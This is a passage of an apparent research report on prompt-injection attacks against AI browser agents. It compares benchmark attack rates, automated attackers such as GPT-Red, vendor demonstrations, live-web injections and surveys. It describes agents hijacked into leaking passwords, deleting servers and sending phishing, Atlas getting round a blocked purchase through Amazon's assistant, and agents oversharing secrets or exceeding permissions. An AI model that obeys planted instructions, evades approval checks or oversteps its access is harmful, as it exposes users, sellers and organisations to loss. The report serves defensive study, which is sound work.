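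Opus 5 had the lowest rate in Anthropic's comparison, followed by Mythos 5 at 2.6% and Fable 5 at 2.8%. The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5%. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on the benchmark. Anthropic has an interest in these comparisons, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the publicly available versions of its competitors' models may have had some. It also warned that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't comparable, because some of the attacks had been developed against that model.

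The Gray Swan benchmark covers coding, software tools and desktop use but gives no separate result for browsing, so a good score on it is no substitute for a browser test. Mythos 5 came second on the benchmark, with an attack success rate of 2.6% in fifteen attempts, but attackers broke 55% of the scenarios in Anthropic's browser test in only ten attempts.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

In December 2025, OpenAI described an attacking model that it had trained to find weaknesses in its Atlas browser agent, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. A stronger successor, GPT-Red, followed in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the new attacker trains at the same time as a group of defending models. For each scenario, OpenAI specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack.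 GPT-Red receives a reward when an attack succeeds, while the defenders receive one for resisting it and still completing the user's task, so they gain nothing by refusing every task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of an earlier public competition, using scenarios GPT-Red hadn't trained on. Against GPT-5.1, it found successful attacks in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had written that human researchers consistently outperformed automated systems at discovering creative attacks. Both claims may have been right when made, since OpenAI used as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest training runs of this kind. But Anthropic's harder browser test relies on human professionals, and an attacker as strong as GPT-Red might find attacks that they missed.

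GPT-Red also weakens a common reason for discounting these tests. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. In one of OpenAI's case studies, GPT-Red had a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. It practised on a simulation, where the machine's owner would not have seen its attempts, and then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals, which included selling an expensive item for $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. Someone planning to attack the clerk's agent could similarly buy the same product and practise on their own account, although they would have to guess what the finance portal looks like.

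OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and trains new models on its attacks. The gains are large but depend on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. It failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which hide instructions in web pages, emails and other material. This report counts only indirect attacks as prompt injection.

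OpenAI and Gray Swan rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's indirect tests, Luna was the most resistant at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol was the most resistant at 20.0% in fifteen attempts, followed by Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%. The gap between the most and least resistant models was less than one percentage point in OpenAI's tests and almost 24 points on the Gray Swan benchmark. A buyer who had seen only OpenAI's figures might have picked Luna, which did worst on the Gray Swan benchmark.

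For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Since OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach in both the training and the test, part of this gain may reflect familiarity with one attacker's style. Gray Swan's test helps to check this: with safeguards on, attackers succeeded against Astra in 8.5% of cases within fifteen attempts, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Astra is clearly better than Sol on both tests, but attack success fell about threefold on Gray Swan's attacks and about eighteenfold on OpenAI's own.

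Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable, because OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition. Sol scored 27.0% on that set but 20.0% on Anthropic's, and the newer attacks may be harder. Astra was probably still more vulnerable than Opus 5, since reducing its score in proportion to the difference in Sol's results would lower it only to about 6%, though this adjustment is crude.

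OpenAI's results also don't separate browsing from other uses. In the closest test in the Astra card, an agent with a browsing task finds a simulated message board, where planted messages encourage it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI built this test to study communication between agents and revised it repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour. Astra's zero is encouraging, but it covers a single setting, so it is much narrower than a zero across 129 scenarios.

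### What other developers publish

Google's two posts on the design of Chrome's protections contain no attack success rate. The Gray Swan figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not a substitute, because of how the competition used that model and because Google has since moved on to Gemini 4.

Microsoft's disclosures are similar. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists three defences: instructions written to resist manipulation, spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the model, and the Prompt Shields filter. A list of defences doesn't show how well they work together, as the November version of Claude demonstrated.

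Anthropic published a Gray Swan score for Meta's Muse Spark, but the score is for a model rather than a browser product. The evidence on Perplexity's Comet comes largely from outside the company. Fortune (2025) reported that Brave had disclosed a flaw in Comet and that several researchers had manipulated Atlas soon after its launch.

Among these companies, only Anthropic gives an attack success rate for browser use alone, both with and without safeguards. A competitor that publishes no such figure is not necessarily safer, even though Anthropic's 16.7% looks worse than no figure at all.

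The published figures also lag behind the products. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for GPT-6.1 Terra and October revisions for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but no update with GPT-6.2 in its title. Anthropic released Claude 5.2 with its own card in November, so the Opus 5 results are no longer the right ones for a customer using Fable 5.2. Newer models are not always more resistant. On the harder browser test, 31.5% of attacks on Opus 4.8 without safeguards succeeded, compared with 17.6% of those tried on the older Opus 4.5.

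## Tests by outside researchers, and why results differ

Outside researchers report much higher attack success rates for the agents they test than Anthropic reports for its own. Their published figures for 2026 range from about 14% to 95%, while Anthropic reports 0% for Opus 5 in the browser with safeguards on. Much of the gap comes from how the tests count successes, but some comes from risks that the developers' tests leave out.

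### Attacks collected from real websites

The highest figure comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*. Nearly all of them are affiliated with Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, and some also with Purdue or Rutgers University. They did not make the models they attacked, but Perplexity competes with several of the companies that did.

Their benchmark has 38,675 pairs of web pages. One page in each pair contains a hidden instruction, and the other is a clean copy. For 32,187 pairs, the team took the instruction from a live page that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept its wording and rewrote the rest of the page to remove personal data. The remaining pairs come from an earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe. About 18% of the instructions try to extract data, and 43% try to make the agent do something the user hasn't authorised.

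The team then attacked seven models on 1,024 tasks. Each model worked as an agent in a sandbox that held made-up private data. The attacker began with the original instruction. After each failure, software reset the sandbox, one model worked out why the attack had failed, and another rewrote the instruction. Each attack stopped at the first success or after 64 attempts.

| Model | Original instruction | After up to 64 attempts | After up to 64 attempts, goals that change an account or file |
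|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The maximum of 95.41% is the share of tasks in which at least one of up to 64 attack attempts worked. It applies to Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, with nothing screening the pages. After each failed attempt, the attacker could also study what the agent had done. A real attacker could do this only by practising on their own copy of the product.

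The last column matters most for an organisation's data. Many of the other attacks only changed what the agent told its user, for example by adding a false statement to a summary. The success rate of those attacks against Sonnet 5 was 40.57%, but the agent rarely did anything to an account.

Screening the pages gave only limited protection. The team trained a small detector and placed it in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It blocked 94.53% of the pages with original instructions, but after 64 attempts the attacker still succeeded in 84.18% of tasks, down from 93.55%. The detector also blocked some clean pages, so the agent completed 91.21% of ordinary tasks instead of 97.85%. Perplexity has an interest in showing that rival models need a detector like this one, and the seven targets did not include Comet. The results are more credible because the team also published the detector's poor performance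 against a persistent attacker.

The team also found that a model can recognise a page as an attack and still follow its hidden instructions. They asked 15 models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a hidden instruction, it had identified that page as an attack in the classification test.

### Harm to others, and tricks without hidden instructions

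Most attack tests consider only harm to the user. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the SOPBench team) introduces StakeBench, a benchmark from June that sorts attacks by who they harm. The tests used a working copy of an online shop, in which the attacker could write only what ordinary customers and sellers can, such as reviews, ratings and product details. Some attacks harmed the user, through unwanted purchases or leaked personal data. Others harmed a seller, through distorted reviews or cancelled orders, or the platform, by getting round its authorisation rules.

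The team tested two open-source agents, NanoBrowser and Browser Use, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 3,168 attacked runs. When the attacker's instruction was in the shop's content, attacks succeeded in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Attacks on sellers succeeded most often. Attacks on users succeeded about half the time, and the agent usually still completed the shopping task, so a user who checked only the order might notice nothing. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the agent behind their detector also completed the user's task in 182 of 194 successful attacks on accounts or files.

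The benchmark recorded some harm to the platform in nearly every successful attack, partly because it assigns at least one platform harm to every planted attack on a user or seller. Both models are from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. Sorting harms by who suffers them is still useful to an organisation, which may be answerable to a supplier if its agent cancels the supplier's order, even when its own data is untouched.

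*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* looks at tricks that criminals first developed for people. It describes the agent as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that misuses its own authority on an attacker's behalf. The study lists 20 attacks, including prompt injections and older forms of web deception, and implements 18. Ten older web threats reappeared, often in a stronger form, and the 14 attacks chosen for a wider test worked across four major models. A fake login page for the finance portal would be an example of older web deception and, like the forged invoice, need not contain any hidden instruction for a filter to find.

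*I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* tests how much personal data agents give to scam websites. The 91 deceptive environments in its benchmark were highly effective at getting leading agents to submit the most sensitive kinds of personal data. As the title suggests, an agent may suspect a scam and submit the data anyway.

### Zenity's demonstrations on five products

Benchmarks mostly test models or open-source agents. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, attacked five commercial products and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026. The table combines the accounts in SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* and Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*.

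| Product | What the hijacked agent did |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Sent a message to every WhatsApp contact; made private GitHub repositories public; ordered goods on Amazon |
| Claude in Chrome | Sent phishing emails; added files to Google Drive; signed in to accounts with one-time codes from the user's mailbox |
| Perplexity Comet | Took every password from a 1Password account and changed its master password; took over the computer |
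| Edge with Copilot | Opened a malicious website that ran malware |
| Chrome with Gemini | Deleted servers that the user rented from Amazon |

The attackers planted their instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* stresses that the user didn't have to click anything. In the published examples, though, the user had given the agent a task that led it to the planted text, such as accepting an invitation. An accounts clerk would easily meet that condition, because the clerk's agent opens strangers' emails all day.

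PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* reports that approval prompts did not reliably stop the attacks. In one case, OpenAI's safeguards blocked Atlas from completing an Amazon purchase, but Atlas then got Amazon's own shopping assistant to complete it.

Google was the only company to fix every flaw Zenity reported to it, and it paid a $1,000 reward. The others said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, didn't consider them worth fixing or already knew about them, but Perplexity fixed the flaw that allowed the takeover of a computer. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) reports that Perplexity had also dealt with the underlying problem in an earlier set of attacks on local files and password managers before Zenity published them in March. OpenAI received its report in January. It replied that prompt injection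 was an active area of research, that it had since strengthened Atlas and that its newer browsing features have the same protections.

The press accounts disagree about which product did best. SC Media picks Chrome, where the researchers couldn't tamper with local files and struggled to make Gemini open a malicious address. Gulf News reports that the researchers considered Atlas the best protected. Both may be right about different parts of the browser, but a handful of successful attacks can't establish a ranking unless we also know how many attacks failed.

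### When the attacker is another extension

In September, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published BragJack, an attack that starts from a malicious browser extension instead of a web page. The extension sends its own commands to the agent through a channel that the browser trusts. Training the model to distrust web pages gives little protection because the commands don't come from a page.

Weizman's attack worked on Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. In Chrome, the extension could read local files and page contents and take screenshots. On Comet, the agent summarised the last five emails in a test account and sent the summary to another address, according to Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge*. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) adds browsing history, the camera and the microphone to what the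 attack could reach.

Google and Microsoft had fixed their flaws by the time Weizman published. According to Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), only those two flaws had received official vulnerability numbers. An organisation that uses one of the other three products should ask the vendor which version contains a fix. Weizman earned $20,500 in rewards for the five flaws and knew of no real attacks of this kind.

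The attack works only if the victim has already installed the malicious extension, but such installations are not rare. In *AiFrame*, Zargarov found 30 extensions posing as AI assistants, with more than 260,000 users in total. The Chrome Web Store had featured several of them. A fix may also not last. AI Central's *Open Sesame!* describes an attack from May in which an extension with no declared permissions could make Claude share a confidential Google Drive file and summarise private emails. Anthropic released a patch that added approval prompts, but the security firm LayerX bypassed it within three hours. Employers can reduce this risk themselves by letting staff install only approved extensions.

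### What security firms stand to gain

Zenity sells protection against the attacks it demonstrates. So did LayerX, which the internet security company Akamai has since bought. In July, LayerX announced that it had made six AI browsers reveal their users' passwords, and The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* reports that most were still vulnerable. Firms like these have a reason to publish successful attacks and leave out failed ones, so nobody can calculate a success rate from their demonstrations.

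A commercial interest doesn't make outside researchers' demonstrations false. When Google or Microsoft fixes a flaw and pays for the report, it confirms, against its own interest, that the flaw existed. The evidence is weaker for flaws that the vendor says it couldn't reproduce. Developers also have a commercial interest, and they choose which of their own tests to publish.

### The same model in different software

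Results differ partly because of the harness. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University, 2026) tested seven models in six open-source harnesses against the same attacks. With GPT-4o, about 16% of attacks succeeded in the harness Agent-E and 57% in Skyvern 2.0. Claude Opus 4.5 was much more resistant, but its rate still ranged from about 8% to 31% depending on the harness. A statistical analysis confirmed that the harness, the model and the combination of the two all affected the outcome.

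A newer harness can be less safe. Planted instructions succeeded in 8.04% of cases in Skyvern 1.0 and 39.79% in Skyvern 2.0, which completed more tasks than any other harness. An agent that is better at completing tasks may also be more likely to carry out an attacker's instructions.

To avoid mistaking incompetence for resistance, the team paired each attack with a harmless task that required the same actions. If the agent failed at both, they excluded the result, so their rates cover only attacks the agent was able to carry out.

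They also included pages that had no planted text but gave the agent an opportunity to do something unsafe. In one, a course selection form had a box for a credit card number, which the agent might fill in. In several harnesses, such pages succeeded about as often as explicit attacks. In SeeAct, they succeeded in 50.00% of cases, compared with 49.37% for the rest of the injection test. The researchers suspect that a blatant attack sometimes alerts the model in a way that an unnecessary box does not. Some of this behaviour is the oversharing that privacy experiments measure, but here it counts towards an attack success rate.

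Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial agents, Claude Computer Use with Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Computer Use with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Planted instructions succeeded in 16.67% of cases against Claude and 14.29% against Gemini. Deceptive page designs succeeded in 22.12% and 25.51% of cases, respectively.

### Outside results beside the developers' zeros

The table sets Anthropic's best-documented zero beside the outside tests.

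| | Anthropic, July | Chen and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, StakeBench | Zenity | BragJack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product version | Claude's browser agent, July 2026 | None; models in a sandbox | Claude and Gemini Computer Use | NanoBrowser, Browser Use | Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Chrome, in 2026 | Chrome before 143.0.7499.192, Edge before 150.0.4078.48, Comet, Opera Neon, Claude in Chrome |
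| Model | Opus 5 | Seven, from Sonnet 5 to Kimi K2 | Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Each product's own | Each product's own |
| Safeguards | Page probes and action classifier | None in the main test | Product defaults | None added | Each product's own | Each product's own |
| Attacker's adaptation | Professional attacks, perhaps not revised against the safeguards | Revised after every failure | Fixed attacks | Fixed attacks | Tailored by hand | Tailored by hand |
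| Parts of the browser in scope | Page content | Page content | Page content and deceptive forms | Reviews, ratings, product details | Pages, mail, calendars, local files, other accounts | Extensions, local files, history |
| Definition of success | Goal reached, per attempt | Goal reached at least once in 64 attempts | Unsafe action, if the agent could do the task | Harmful action carried out | One working demonstration | One working demonstration |
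| Number of trials | 1,290 attempts | 1,024 tasks per model | 345 web tasks per product | 468 runs per combination | No rate | No rate |
| Result | 0% | 30.66% to 95.41% | 14.29% to 25.51% | 41.67% to 68.59% | More than 20 flaws | All five hijacked |

The closest comparison is for Sonnet 5, which Anthropic and Chen and colleagues both tested without safeguards. Anthropic's attackers succeeded in 9 of 129 scenarios (7%) with ten attempts per scenario, while Chen's team succeeded in 30.66% of tasks with up to 64 attempts per task. However, Chen's team had a success rate of only 7.90% for goals that changed an account or file. If Anthropic's scenarios are mostly of that kind, the two results are compatible, although the close match is partly luck because the numbers of attempts differed.

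The definition of success can change a result tenfold within one study. When the attacker's goal had to be met in full, the original instructions in BrowseSafe++ worked on Sonnet 5 in 2.05% of tasks. The team also tested separately whether agents resist the attacks they recognise, and there a judge counted any step towards following the instruction, even adopting a tone of voice. By that measure, Sonnet 5 followed instructions it had recognised as attacks on 19.74% of pages. The second test's prompt also differed by telling the agent not to pause for confirmation.

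A successful demonstration can also be consistent with a near-zero success rate, because a security firm may work on a product for months before presenting the attack that succeeded, and even a small chance per attempt adds up over many attempts. BragJack doesn't conflict even with Anthropic's result of zero, because Anthropic tested instructions in pages, not commands from other extensions.

Anthropic's results and those of outside researchers largely agree on page screening. The detector that Chen's team attacked made only a modest difference, as did Anthropic's page probes in its desktop test. None of the outside tests in the table measured a success rate against the version of Anthropic's action classifier that produced the zero success rate, so only Anthropic's own evidence so far supports the claim that this classifier stops nearly all attacks.

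Some disagreements remain after accounting for these differences, including over which model to choose. GPT-5.5 resisted the original instructions in BrowseSafe++ better than Sonnet 5 did, but it was more than twice as vulnerable once the attacker could adapt. Both results are sound, but a buyer who expects determined attackers should give more weight to the second. The harness also affects results, so a developer's score for a model can't be applied to another company's browser that uses the same model, even if the attacks are identical.

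The other real disagreement is about what counts as a flaw. Zenity's *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026) attributes the products' exposure to "design choices, not vulnerabilities", such as Comet's access to local files and Claude's ability to run scripts on any website. Some vendors declined to fix what Zenity reported, and OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report because it lacked a complete injection. More testing won't settle this, because a vendor can accept that an agent has this access and still consider it necessary for the product. An organisation that disagrees has to remove the access itself, for instance by keeping its password manager out of the agent's browser profile.

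## What has been observed in real use

Attack tests show what a determined attacker can make a browser agent do, but not how many attackers are trying or how often they succeed. Security companies have searched live websites for hidden instructions, and breach investigators and survey teams have studied what happens inside organisations. Attempted attacks are easy to find, though most are crude, but confirmed losses are much harder to find, partly because the usual logs record an agent's clicks in the same way as its user's.

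### Hidden instructions on live websites

Google searched for injected instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages each month. Software first selected pages containing well-known injection phrases. Google then used Gemini to assess each suspicious passage's purpose and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

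Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as an instruction to change the agent's tone. Some site owners tried to shape AI summaries or get assistants to recommend their business over others. Others tried to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google classed attempts to steal data or delete files as malicious. Only a few injections sought data, and the example Google published was a site owner's experiment. Google thought the file-deletion command it gave as an example was unlikely to work.

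The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no count, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The scan also couldn't show whether any agent had obeyed the instructions. It may have missed attacks with unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, including the clerk's inbox, the most likely place for an attack.

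Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, the research team of a company that sells protection against these attacks, analysed detections from its own security systems. In the largest group, 28.6%, the attacker only tried to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. In another 14.2%, the attacker tried to destroy data, and in 6.2%, to trigger payments or other transactions. Unit 42 gave no total, so these shares don't show how common the attacks are.

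In four of the 12 cases Unit 42 describes in detail, attackers tried to make an agent spend money, including $5,000 through PayPal in one case. Only one case involved an attempt to get confidential information, which was a company's contact data. Unit 42 rated each attack by the harm it would do if it worked, so it counted an instruction to "delete your database" as critical, even though an agent without access to a database couldn't carry it out.

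A scam page advertising military glasses contained the most elaborate attack, with 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advert. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an advert checker in actual use.

Other security firms have found more attacks aimed at money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten injections that Forcepoint found. Their aims included financial fraud and the theft of API keys, which work much like passwords for programs. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

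Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that Zscaler documented. One was a payment scam disguised as software documentation, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both sets of attackers first pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them.

To turn such findings into a risk, an organisation would need three numbers. If its agents read $N$ pages, a share $f$ of those pages contains a malicious instruction, and a share $q$ of those instructions works, the expected number of hijackings is

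$H = N f q.$

The real injections in BrowseSafe++ suggest that $q$ is roughly 0.5% to 4%, depending on the model, when nobody adapts the attack. The scans by Google and Unit 42 don't give a value for $f$. If $f$ were one page in 100,000 and $q$ were 2%, an organisation whose agents read a million pages a month would expect one hijacking every five months. Even a good estimate of $f$ from the public web would be little help for the clerk's inbox, because an attacker can email the accounts department directly.

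### Demonstrations and confirmed losses

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) defines a breach as the confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party, not just potential exposure. Zenity's hijackings and BragJack don't count as breaches under this definition because they were demonstrations by researchers.

The clearest incidents outside the laboratory involve AI tools other than browser agents. In the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, attackers hijacked an internal AI tool. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes an accidental exposure at Meta, where an agent answered a technical question on an internal forum without permission. An employee followed its advice, which for more than two hours gave engineers access to large amounts of company data they weren't authorised to see. Meta confirmed the incident but said that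 no user data had been mishandled.

A third case is closer to a browser agent's ordinary work. TechRadar's *I leaked secrets* reports that an engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The assistant needed one access token from a configuration file, but it read the whole file and sent all of it, including passwords for live systems and a token for the personnel system, to an external AI service. It did so in ten sessions over three weeks. The security firm NordLayer found the leak with its own monitoring tool.

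A browser agent does much the same when its harness sends a whole staff list to the developer because the task needs the employees' ages. Under Verizon's definition, this is a breach if the employer has not authorised the developer to receive the data. An unapproved agent could therefore cause a breach without an attacker or any malfunction.

None of these incidents is a confirmed loss of sensitive data through a browser agent. The lack of a well-known case is only weak evidence of safety, because a loss becomes public only if the organisation notices it, traces it to the agent and tells somebody. If each loss has a probability $d$ of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ losses produce no public case is

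$(1 - d)^n.$

Suppose organisations trace one in five losses to the agent and publish one in ten of those, so $d$ is 2%. These figures are invented, but they don't seem extreme. If there were fifty real losses, there would be a 36% chance that none became public.

The largest collections of breaches don't yet cover much of the period in which AI browser agents have been in use. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries that took place between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. OpenAI launched Atlas in the last month of that period, and Anthropic's extension was still a pilot. The next edition should be the first to cover a full year of these products.

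Incidents involving browser agents may be hard to find in Verizon's data. Verizon sorts the causes of incidents into seven broad categories, such as hacking, misuse and error, and none is specific to AI agents. Its investigators also often lack details of a case, which they attribute partly to a "culture of secrecy".

### Telling the agent's actions from the user's

Suppose a supplier complains that it hasn't been paid, and the finance portal shows that its bank account number was changed. The change is logged under the name of a clerk who uses a browser agent, because it was made in the clerk's logged-in session. The company's network log shows a request from the clerk's browser. Investigators can't tell from either log whether the clerk typed the number, the agent misread it, or the agent followed instructions in an attacker's email.

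HackerNoon's *SquareX Shows AI Browsers Fall Prey to OAuth Attacks* (2025), a press release from the browser security firm SquareX, stated that nobody could tell the user's activity from Comet's, since both produce network requests from the same browser. SquareX sells a product meant to solve this problem, and its claim is more than a year old. But when an agent has no identity of its own, the difficulty follows from how logged-in sessions work.

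The browser's history may not show who was responsible either. SC Media reports that Zenity showed at Black Hat how a malicious website could fill the history with pages the user had never chosen to visit. All five products were susceptible. An investigator who relied on the history might therefore blame the user for something a website had done.

A better record would contain the user's request, the pages the agent read and each action it took. The conversation stored by the provider may include some of this, though OpenAI keeps no separate complete record for Chrome. Microsoft's planned agent logs would help, at least in Edge. The consultancy Ankura (2026) recommends that organisations collect agent activity as a separate source of monitoring data. They need to set this up before an incident because they may not be able to reconstruct the record afterwards.

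In a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, only 32% of respondents said they could "very clearly" distinguish an AI agent's actions from a person's (Baron, 2026, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*). The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, ran the survey. Aembit, which sells identity management for AI agents, paid for it and helped write the questions.

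The survey's summary describes the other 68% as unable to distinguish them clearly, which is too strong because that group includes everyone who chose a weaker answer than "very clearly". In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it, though only 25% agreed strongly. The two results are compatible because a company may know that a clerk started an invoice task but not who entered the wrong account number.

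The survey covered all kinds of agents, many of which have their own accounts. Browser agents that work in a user's session are most like those that act under a person's identity, an arrangement that 31% of respondents reported. Baron doesn't give separate results for that group, so the 68% figure may understate the problem for browser agents.

### Personal accounts and unapproved extensions

An organisation can't log an agent it doesn't know about. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Regular use means opening an AI platform at least once every 15 days, so the figure includes people who occasionally ask a chatbot to improve an email. The study's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes the 45% as use of unapproved AI, but the figure also includes approved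 tools.

Two thirds of AI users (67%) used it through accounts that didn't belong to their employer, down from 72% the year before. But far more people now use AI. If these percentages apply equally to regular users, the share of all employees who regularly use AI through an outside account rose from about 11% to 30%.

Administrator controls and promises not to train on customers' data often come only with business plans, so an employee who signs in with a personal account may be using the same model without those protections.

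At the average company, more than 15% of users had installed AI browser extensions without authorisation. Verizon warns that these extensions often collect and keep information about the pages a user visits, including internal ones. The figure would include extensions that only summarise pages, so it doesn't measure the use of browser agents specifically. It still shows that many employers don't control which AI tools can read their staff's browsers.

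Verizon gives no sample size for these three figures, but a related finding is based on about 4.3 million alerts from data loss prevention software about staff who meant no harm. Sending data to unapproved AI services was the third most common type of event, and its share had quadrupled in a year. Staff most often sent source code, and 3.2% of events involved research or technical documents.

Akamai's *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026) reports that nearly half of workplace AI conversations take place through personal accounts. This is compatible with Verizon's 67%, which counts users rather than conversations. Gomez also reports that nearly 75% of AI browser extensions request permissions that Akamai rates as high or critical.

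This kind of monitoring records what people do rather than what they remember doing, but only on devices and connections the employer monitors. It misses an employee who photographs a contract with a personal phone and uploads the photo at home. It may also record that text went to an AI service without showing whether the employee pasted it or an agent captured it from a page.

### Surveys of agents that exceed their permissions

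In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of respondents said that their organisations' AI agents had exceeded their intended permissions, which is the best-known figure on this problem. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) takes its title from this figure, and *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) gives the more exact wording, that agents do so "occasionally or sometimes". The survey received 445 responses from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Zenity paid for it and helped write the questionnaire.

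Only 8% answered that violations never happened. Zenity's chief executive described them as routine for nine in ten organisations, apparently counting everyone who didn't answer "never", including those who answered "rarely".

Two other surveys had similar findings. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) included questions about incidents. The Paypers reports that Token Security commissioned the survey, which had 418 respondents in January 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* covers a survey that Enterprise Management Associates conducted for Cequence Security. Security companies sponsored all three surveys.

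| Sponsor | Responses | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity | 445 | Agents exceed intended permissions occasionally or sometimes | 53% |
| Zenity | 445 | Security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Token Security | 418 | Agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| Cequence Security | 202 | Agents acted outside their intended scope | 65% |
| Cequence Security | 202 | Such actions had a measurable effect on the organisation | 29% |

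The two figures for incidents in the past year differ by 18 percentage points, far more than chance would explain in random samples of this size. The surveys took place only a few months apart, so a rise in incidents is unlikely to account for the whole gap. The surveys may have used different definitions of an incident or attracted different people. Professionals who have had trouble with agents may also be more willing to answer surveys about them.

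In the Token Security survey, 61% of those who reported incidents, or about 40% of all respondents, said that data had been exposed. Far fewer cases are public, probably because organisations keep most incidents private and also count minor ones. Exposure can mean only that an agent was able to read a folder it shouldn't have had access to, which does not meet Verizon's definition of a breach.

None of the surveys separates browser agents from other agents. Their results may include incidents that have little to do with reading web pages, such as a server-management agent exceeding its permissions. They may also miss cases where a browser agent overshares data while staying within the permissions of the user's account. Respondents can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and in the Zenity survey only 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to AI agents.

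The surveys also count organisations rather than tasks, so they can't provide an error rate. A company whose agents overstepped twice in 50 tasks could truthfully answer "occasionally", and so could one whose agents overstepped twice in 100,000.

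## Time saved and time spent on supervision

Organisations accept the risk of mistakes, leaks and attacks because they expect browser agents to save their staff time. Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of how much time these agents save on office work with sensitive data. The closest evidence comes from usage logs, a comparison of agents with human workers and an experiment with ordinary web applications.

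### What researchers have measured

People who recommend AI browsers often assume the browsers save time. In ITPro's article, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute called the productivity gains real but gave no figure.

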